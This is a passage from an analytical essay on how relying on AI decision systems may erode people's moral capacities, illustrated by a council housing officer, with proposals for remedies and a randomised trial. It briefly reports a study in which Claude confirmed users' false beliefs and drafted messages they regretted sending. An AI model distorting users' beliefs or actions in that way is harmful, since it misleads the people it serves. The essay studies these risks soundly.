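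The worry applies even if the machines make no mistakes and nobody loses a skill. Suppose a council's system houses everyone well, and a man who could have written a good appeal never needs to write one. His ability may be intact, but he has stopped thinking of housing as something he and his neighbours could change. If the council later cuts the number of flats, perhaps nobody will think to object. This is close to what Kant called self-incurred minority.

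Receiving benefits does not by itself make people passive. People with running water are no less responsible than people who carry water from a well, and they have more time for other things. Danaher's argument therefore depends on how much of life machines take over and what people do instead. In *Automation and Utopia*, also published in 2019, he was more hopeful about life without work, arguing that people could flourish by playing games and pursuing their own projects. But games exercise moral responsibility only slightly, as Shepherd also observes, because most decisions in them are not moral ones. Someone who spent her days on chess and crosswords might be very active but rarely have to answer to anyone for her decisions.

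### The case for delegating

Supporters of delegation can reply that practice on routine cases has little value. Wood and Rebera describe judgement as a limited resource that people should use where they need it most. The reply doesn't depend on any theory of mental fatigue, because the officer's working day is also limited. If the system dealt with the forty lettings in which one household clearly comes first, she could visit both households in the forty-first.

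This would give her more practice at hard decisions and probably better feedback. It assumes, though, that the council gives her the time it saves, when it might just as easily employ fewer officers. It also assumes that people can learn to handle hard cases without having handled easy ones. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, so the operator has to step in at the most difficult moments with the least recent practice. A trainee may need the forty easy lettings to recognise what is unusual about the next one.

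Advice can also teach. If an adviser explains why the stairs matter, an officer may notice them in the next file without being told. Žnidarič and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which ChatGPT improved students' learning overall, though the benefit tended to shrink with prolonged use or when the chatbot replaced the students' own thinking. The students were learning academic subjects with known answers, so it is uncertain whether moral advice works the same way. An officer whose job is to click "approve" also has little reason to try to understand an explanation.

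### Remedies

A simple remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other designs that interrupt people's reliance on a machine. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. They accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with explanations, but still accepted many. Participants disliked the designs that helped them most. Budzyń and colleagues recommend studying such techniques, known as cognitive forcing, as a protection against deskilling.

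With this remedy, a housing officer still gets practice, because she compares both households before she sees the ranking. If her choice differs from the ranking, she also learns that one of the two left something out. But the council saves hardly any of her time. It could require her to decide first in one letting out of ten, chosen at random, and show her the ranking straight away in the others.

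Aviation relies on regular unaided practice, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions allow. Studies only partly agree on which skills need this practice most. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying was mostly intact even when they seldom practised it. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, and those whose minds wandered while the automation was on did worse. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016), however, studied 126 pilots and found weaker hand-flying among long-haul pilots, who land less often. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

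If moral judgement resembles the thinking part of flying, it may need more protection than manual skill does. But setting aside some days for unaided work may not be enough. The Polish doctors worked without the software on many days, and if the software caused their decline, those days did not prevent it. What people do on those days probably matters. An officer could work through old files and then discuss her choices with a colleague, which would give her more feedback than live lettings do. Vallor doubts that simulations have the "situational richness and moral gravity" to produce real virtue. An officer who knows that nobody will lose a home may care less about the answer, but old files could still help her to notice things.

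Some evidence also supports prompts that ask for reasons. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors from relying on automation when they expected to account for their overall performance or their accuracy. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people think most self-critically when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. If they are asked afterwards, they tend to defend what they have already done. The council should therefore ask the officer for her reasons before the ranking appears, because asking after she has approved the top name would mostly give her practice in inventing rationales.

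These experiments measured errors during the task, and none tested whether people kept their skills for years. They support the remedies as ways to keep people's attention on a decision. The claim that paying this attention often enough preserves the capacity is a further assumption.

Vallor prefers to automate only where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and elsewhere to use machines to inform people and give them feedback. That would answer Shepherd's complaint better than the old way of working did. A system could remind the officer each spring of the households she turned down and tell her where they live now. She might learn that the man had fallen, or that he had moved in with his sister and was glad to be away from the stairs.

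## Which losses would go unnoticed

A council will pay for feedback and unaided practice only if it believes its officers are losing something, and it may see no sign of that. An officer who has stopped catching the ranking system's mistakes will report fewer of them, so her manager may conclude the system has improved.

Four conditions make a loss hard to notice:

1. The machine keeps the results good.
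2. The weakened capacity is the one that would detect the loss.
3. No outside test exists.
4. Everyone changes together.

An officer who relies on a ranking could meet all four of these conditions, whereas a pianist who stops practising meets none. No machine plays for her, she can still hear her wrong notes, so can her audience, and other pianists have kept practising.

### How a loss stays hidden

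With a chatbot's help, a beginner's essay can read like an expert's, which *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) calls "output-competence decoupling". This may mislead both the reader and the writer about the writer's skill. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people AI help with twenty logic problems from the American law school admission test. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, they scored about three points above the norm but overestimated their own scores by about four points on average. People often overrate themselves without AI too, and a single session cannot show that anyone lost a skill. But people who misjudge how well they do with a machine are unlikely to know how well they would do alone.

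Good results are less likely to hide a loss if the person still checks them. But Žnidarič and colleagues describe research suggesting that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. This would fit the finding that people rarely say "I don't know" once an AI has offered them an answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which sustained use of AI reduced the vigilance people need to catch its mistakes.

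In a version of this problem that Wood and Rebera call insidious, people always hand over the same narrow task first because doing so frees the most attention for everything else. An officer might let the system read every medical letter, for example, and gradually become worse at reading them. Wood and Rebera know of no sure remedy but suggest that self-reflection may help. It would help an officer who still reads some letters herself and notices that she finds them harder, but not one who never reads them, because she would have no difficulty to notice.

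She could learn of the loss from an outside test. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, calls deskilling the most visible way AI can harm trainees, because they start to fail assessments they used to pass. This is a good objection to the idea that such losses are hidden, but it applies only where people were assessed before the machine arrived, and few housing offices have ever tested an officer's judgement. Doctors have examinations and laboratory results, which allowed researchers to find a fall in performance at unaided colonoscopies. Even that study did not report how long the doctors had spent looking, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes.

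People must also be tested without the machine. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review of studies. Several found that people performed better with generative AI, but no better than others, and sometimes worse, after losing access to it.

Comparison with colleagues is the last safeguard, and it fails if they are all getting worse at the same rate. A manager who ranks her officers against one another each year will see no one fall behind. She also cannot easily find unaffected officers by asking who uses AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people used AI for simple tasks more often than people predicted, that they overestimated the time and effort it saved, and that using it made these misjudgements worse.

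### Thirty errors in a thousand cases

Suppose a council's system selects the wrong household for a flat in 30 of every 1,000 cases, and an officer reviews every selection. If the share of errors she catches falls from 60% to 20%, the number that remain rises from 12 to 24. Twice as many households then lose a flat they should have had, but the share of correct lettings falls only from 98.8% to 97.6%, so the council could miss the change.

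To find out whether the error rate has risen, the council could compare decisions from an earlier and a later period. A standard formula gives the number of decisions it needs in each:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of wrong lettings in the two periods, 0.012 and 0.024. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives the council an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size. The council would need about 1,900 decisions from each period. An officer who makes 250 decisions a year would need nearly eight years before the decline and nearly eight after it to make that many.

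The calculation assumes that the system's error rate stays at 3%, that the cases are independent, and that the officer's catch rate is constant within each period. It also assumes that the officer never overturns a correct selection, and that somebody eventually finds out which lettings were wrong, though a housing office would probably miss some. The table shows what happens if the officer does overturn correct selections, or if the supplier improves the system.

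| Situation, per 1,000 cases | System's errors | Errors she catches | Correct selections she overturns | Wrong lettings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert officer | 30 | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| Inattentive officer | 30 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| Alert officer who sometimes overrules the system wrongly | 30 | 18 | 12 | 24 |
| Inattentive officer with a better system | 15 | 3 | 0 | 12 |

An alert officer who wrongly overturns 12 of the 970 correct selections leaves as many wrong lettings as an inattentive one who overturns none of them. If an officer gradually changes from the first to the second, the number of wrong lettings stays at 24 throughout, and counting them over more decisions would not reveal the change. A system upgrade can also hide a decline in her attention. If the supplier halves the system's errors while her catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, the council still sees 12 wrong lettings in every 1,000.

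Applicants have then lost nothing as long as the system keeps working. But suppose a faulty update makes the system produce 100 errors in every 1,000 cases. The alert officer would leave 40 of them uncorrected, and the inattentive one would leave 80. Before the update, the council would have had no reason to think that its safeguard had weakened.

### What users of a chatbot noticed

The largest relevant study outside the laboratory is *Who's in Charge?*, in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could distort a person's life: by leading her to believe something false, to adopt a value judgement that was not really hers, or to act against her own values. AI models rated each conversation's potential for each kind of distortion, then looked for signs that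 it had happened. The table combines their results with the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What is distorted | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that the user's neighbours are spying on her | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user lets Claude decide whether her partner is a bad person | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
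| Actions | The user sends her mother a message that Claude wrote | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Severe potential was therefore rare, occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. The last figure for actions is slightly higher than the one before it because the signs of actual distortion come from conversations with moderate as well as severe potential.

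Some users who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives regretted it immediately. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and said they should have listened to their intuition. They noticed something had gone wrong because the message caused a quarrel and they still had some idea of what they would have said themselves. By contrast, most of those who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them.

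Sharma and colleagues found no actual distortion of value judgements, but they could have detected it only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. A user who had adopted Claude's view of her partner without saying so would have looked the same as one who had reached that view herself. The finding therefore doesn't rule out a great deal of distortion.

Users' ratings would not have revealed the problem either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, but those signs often included regret, so these were largely users who had noticed. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings.

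Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Claude models did the rating. The company had an interest in low figures, although it also published the unflattering result about approval. When the researchers checked the ratings against human ones, more than 95% were within one level, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so they could not follow anyone over time.

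Even perfect ratings would not measure lost capacities. Sharma and colleagues say they are concerned with outcomes, and give the example of a busy person who asks an AI to write her public comment on a plan to clear a forest. If the comment misrepresents her views, something has gone wrong, even though she can still write a better one herself. Conversely, they do not count losing a skill as disempowering unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her values. For example, someone with satellite navigation can forget how to steer by the stars without being disempowered.

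### A ranking of the five capacities

A loss of self-regulation would probably be the hardest to notice, followed by losses of care, judgement, authorship and answerability. No one has measured this, so the ranking is based on how well each capacity fits the four conditions.

| Capacity | How a machine keeps results good | Does the loss impair its own detection? | Outside test | What happens if everyone changes |
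|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-regulation** | It flags the favouritism its designers thought of | Yes, because she stops checking herself | Counts of who got flats, if someone thinks to make them | Unflagged favouritism looks like normal practice |
| **Care** | It writes kind letters and sends reminders | Partly, because she asks fewer questions | Weak, because recipients mostly see the words | Applicants stop expecting anyone to ring |
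| **Judgement** | Its rankings are usually right | Yes, for facts she no longer looks for | Good for facts, poor for weighing | Officers agree because they follow the same ranking |
| **Authorship** | Fewer lettings go badly, so she seldom has harm to own | Partly, because she stops asking what happened | Records of who chose, and her response to harm | "The system did it" becomes a normal reply |
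| **Answerability** | It drafts plausible reasons | Little, because the applicant can still object | A further question, checked against records | Applicants stop asking for reasons |

The loss of self-regulation is the most likely to go unnoticed, because self-regulation includes the monitoring that would reveal the loss. An officer who finds no fault in this year's lettings may have been fair or may have stopped looking for faults, and both feel the same to her. Self-regulation also matters most when nobody else is checking, so few other people could notice its loss.

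A loss of care is easier to notice, because a person may realize she has forgotten an applicant's name, and her colleagues may remark that she has grown cold. But she can also care less without knowing it. If she stops asking how people are managing, she hears less bad news, and a machine can keep her letters sounding warm.

Judgement comes third, even though a person needs good judgement to recognise bad judgement, because other people can test much of it, for instance with files that lack an important fact. They have no comparable way to test whether an officer is concerned about the man.

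People are bad at remembering which parts of their work they produced themselves, but records can correct them. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for ideas on problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then for a sentence about each idea. Participants did each step sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when the participant had done both. At those odds, someone who was right nine times out of ten about her unaided ideas would be right only about three times out of ten about the chatbot's. Participants also overestimated their accuracy.

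Remembering where an idea came from is only a small part of taking responsibility for a consequence. But an officer who cannot remember whether she chose the family or approved the system's choice will have trouble knowing what she should take responsibility for. The council's log can show which she did, and the man can see whether she responds when he falls.

Answerability comes last because its loss shows when someone keeps asking for reasons. But a fluent answer proves little. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with moral statements, for example that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale. They then had the participants read some of their answers aloud and explain them. The researchers had used a hidden paper slip to reverse two of the statements, so that someone who had opposed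 surveillance now appeared to support it. Sixty-nine percent of participants failed to notice at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice than others.

The experiment shows that an officer could give the man a convincing defence of a choice she never made. It does not show that anyone had lost a capacity, since no machine was involved. To detect such a defence, the man would have to compare the officer's answer with reasons she had recorded before the decision. The loss of answerability is therefore the easiest to notice only where people ask for reasons and can check them.

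The best objection to this ranking is that it treats judgement as one thing. It is easy to test whether an officer notices a fact, but a test of how she weighs facts has to rely on somebody else's weights. If every officer slowly adopted the system's weights, they would agree with one another and with the system, and their decisions would look excellent. Favouritism, by contrast, is testable even though the officer can't see it, because researchers can compare her choices with the standard she professes. Researchers detected no value distortion in the Claude study, which fits this objection, since nobody outside the conversation knew what the user's own judgement would have been.

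The objection shows that self-regulation is not always the hardest loss to notice. Weighing should probably rank equally with it, while the rest of judgement keeps its current rank. But someone who monitors herself may notice that her weights have drifted, for instance when she rereads an old decision and finds that she would now decide differently without knowing why. If she also loses self-regulation, she loses this way of noticing the drift.

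### A decline in the population

A society could also become less moral without any of its members losing anything. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) use a mathematical model to describe how this might happen. People in the model meet in pairs, and each can cooperate or take advantage of the other. Neighbouring councils are in a similar position if each wants the other to rehouse its difficult tenants but would rather not take any in return.

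In one of their illustrations, two people earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that person earns 5 and the other earns 0. Selfish people care only about these earnings. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3, so it is worth 6 to them. If *q* is the chance that the other person cooperates, a conditional cooperator expects 6*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) from defecting, so she cooperates only if *q* is at least one half. Nobody can see what type the other person is, so if fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, everyone defects.

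Ao and Wu then let people act through an AI. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unrestricted one leaves the choice to its user. Each person can see which kind the other has chosen. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows it will cooperate, so she cooperates too. This makes moral AI worth using once conditional cooperators exceed one sixth of the population. Selfish people never choose it, and they defect against those who do.

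Suppose that 40% of people are conditional cooperators. Without moral AI, everyone defects and earns 1. When it is available, the model's formulas imply that 70% of the conditional cooperators choose it. Conditional cooperators then earn about 1.3 on average, and selfish people earn about 2.1. Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher earnings becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls until it reaches one sixth. At that point nobody uses moral AI, everyone defects again, and fewer people are left who would cooperate if they trusted one another.

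In the model, selfish people become a larger share of the population, but no individual becomes more selfish. Ao and Wu distinguish this shift from an erosion of people's own moral preferences. A test that followed individuals would detect no change. For much of the decline, a survey of behaviour would even show more cooperation than before the AI arrived.

The model contains no data, and real people can learn, punish cheats and change their minds. Its result also depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse, everyone may adopt moral AI and avoid anyone who doesn't. Moral and selfish people then earn the same and the decline stops, though other outcomes still favour selfish people. With the same payoffs, if people see the other person's choice of AI only 80% of the time, moral AI goes out of use sooner and the decline stops at about 21%.

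### A study that could expose a hidden loss

Researchers would learn more from tests on old files if they ran them as part of a randomised trial. Suppose forty councils plan to buy the same ranking system. Researchers could draw lots to decide which twenty introduce it now and which twenty introduce it two years later. They would test every officer before the trial begins and every six months afterwards. With the officers' consent, they would also log chatbot use in the waiting councils, because people are poor at estimating their own use.

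Some of the files would come with a ranking and some without. The researchers would plant errors in the rankings, such as an overlooked doctor's letter, and each officer would estimate how many she had caught. This avoids the problem of the 1,900 decisions because the researchers know where every mistake is. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 20% takes only about 25 planted errors in each period, using the same formula with a correction for small numbers. Comparing whole councils would take more, since officers who work together tend to resemble one another. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether staff notice.

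The other capacities need different tests. To test self-regulation, researchers could ask officers whether an applicant's politeness should count, and months later give them two files that differ only in how polite the applicant was. To test care, an actor playing an applicant could mention that he has not been out all week, and researchers could note whether the officer asks about it. To test authorship, they could ask an officer a week later which households she had chosen and which she had only approved. To test answerability, they could compare the reasons she gives an applicant with those she recorded beforehand. In a few practice cases, they could also reverse her recorded choice, as Hall and colleagues did, and see whether she defends the reversed choice. Officers would have to agree in advance to some deception and learn the truth afterwards.

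Weighing is the hardest part to test. A panel of experienced officers who had never used the ranking could read decisions from both groups without knowing which group made each one. If the panel disagreed with the officers who used the ranking, that would show that those officers had come to weigh considerations differently, though it would not prove them wrong.

The clearest sign of a hidden loss would be that officers' results stay good with the system and fall without it, while the scores they predict don't change. The researchers should then test again, offering a bonus for each planted error the officers catch. If the officers improve immediately, they still have the capacity but had stopped using it. If they improve only after several weeks of practice, the skill had weakened.

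The study could also compare remedies. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people handed less of their thinking to a language model when they received feedback connecting their recent use of it with their own practice. Some of the councils could send their officers a monthly note with this kind of feedback.

Regular tests might keep officers alert and so prevent the loss the study is meant to detect. Officers in a few councils should therefore take the test only at the end. Researchers should also test each year's new recruits, because a study that follows the same officers would miss a change in the kind of person who takes the job.
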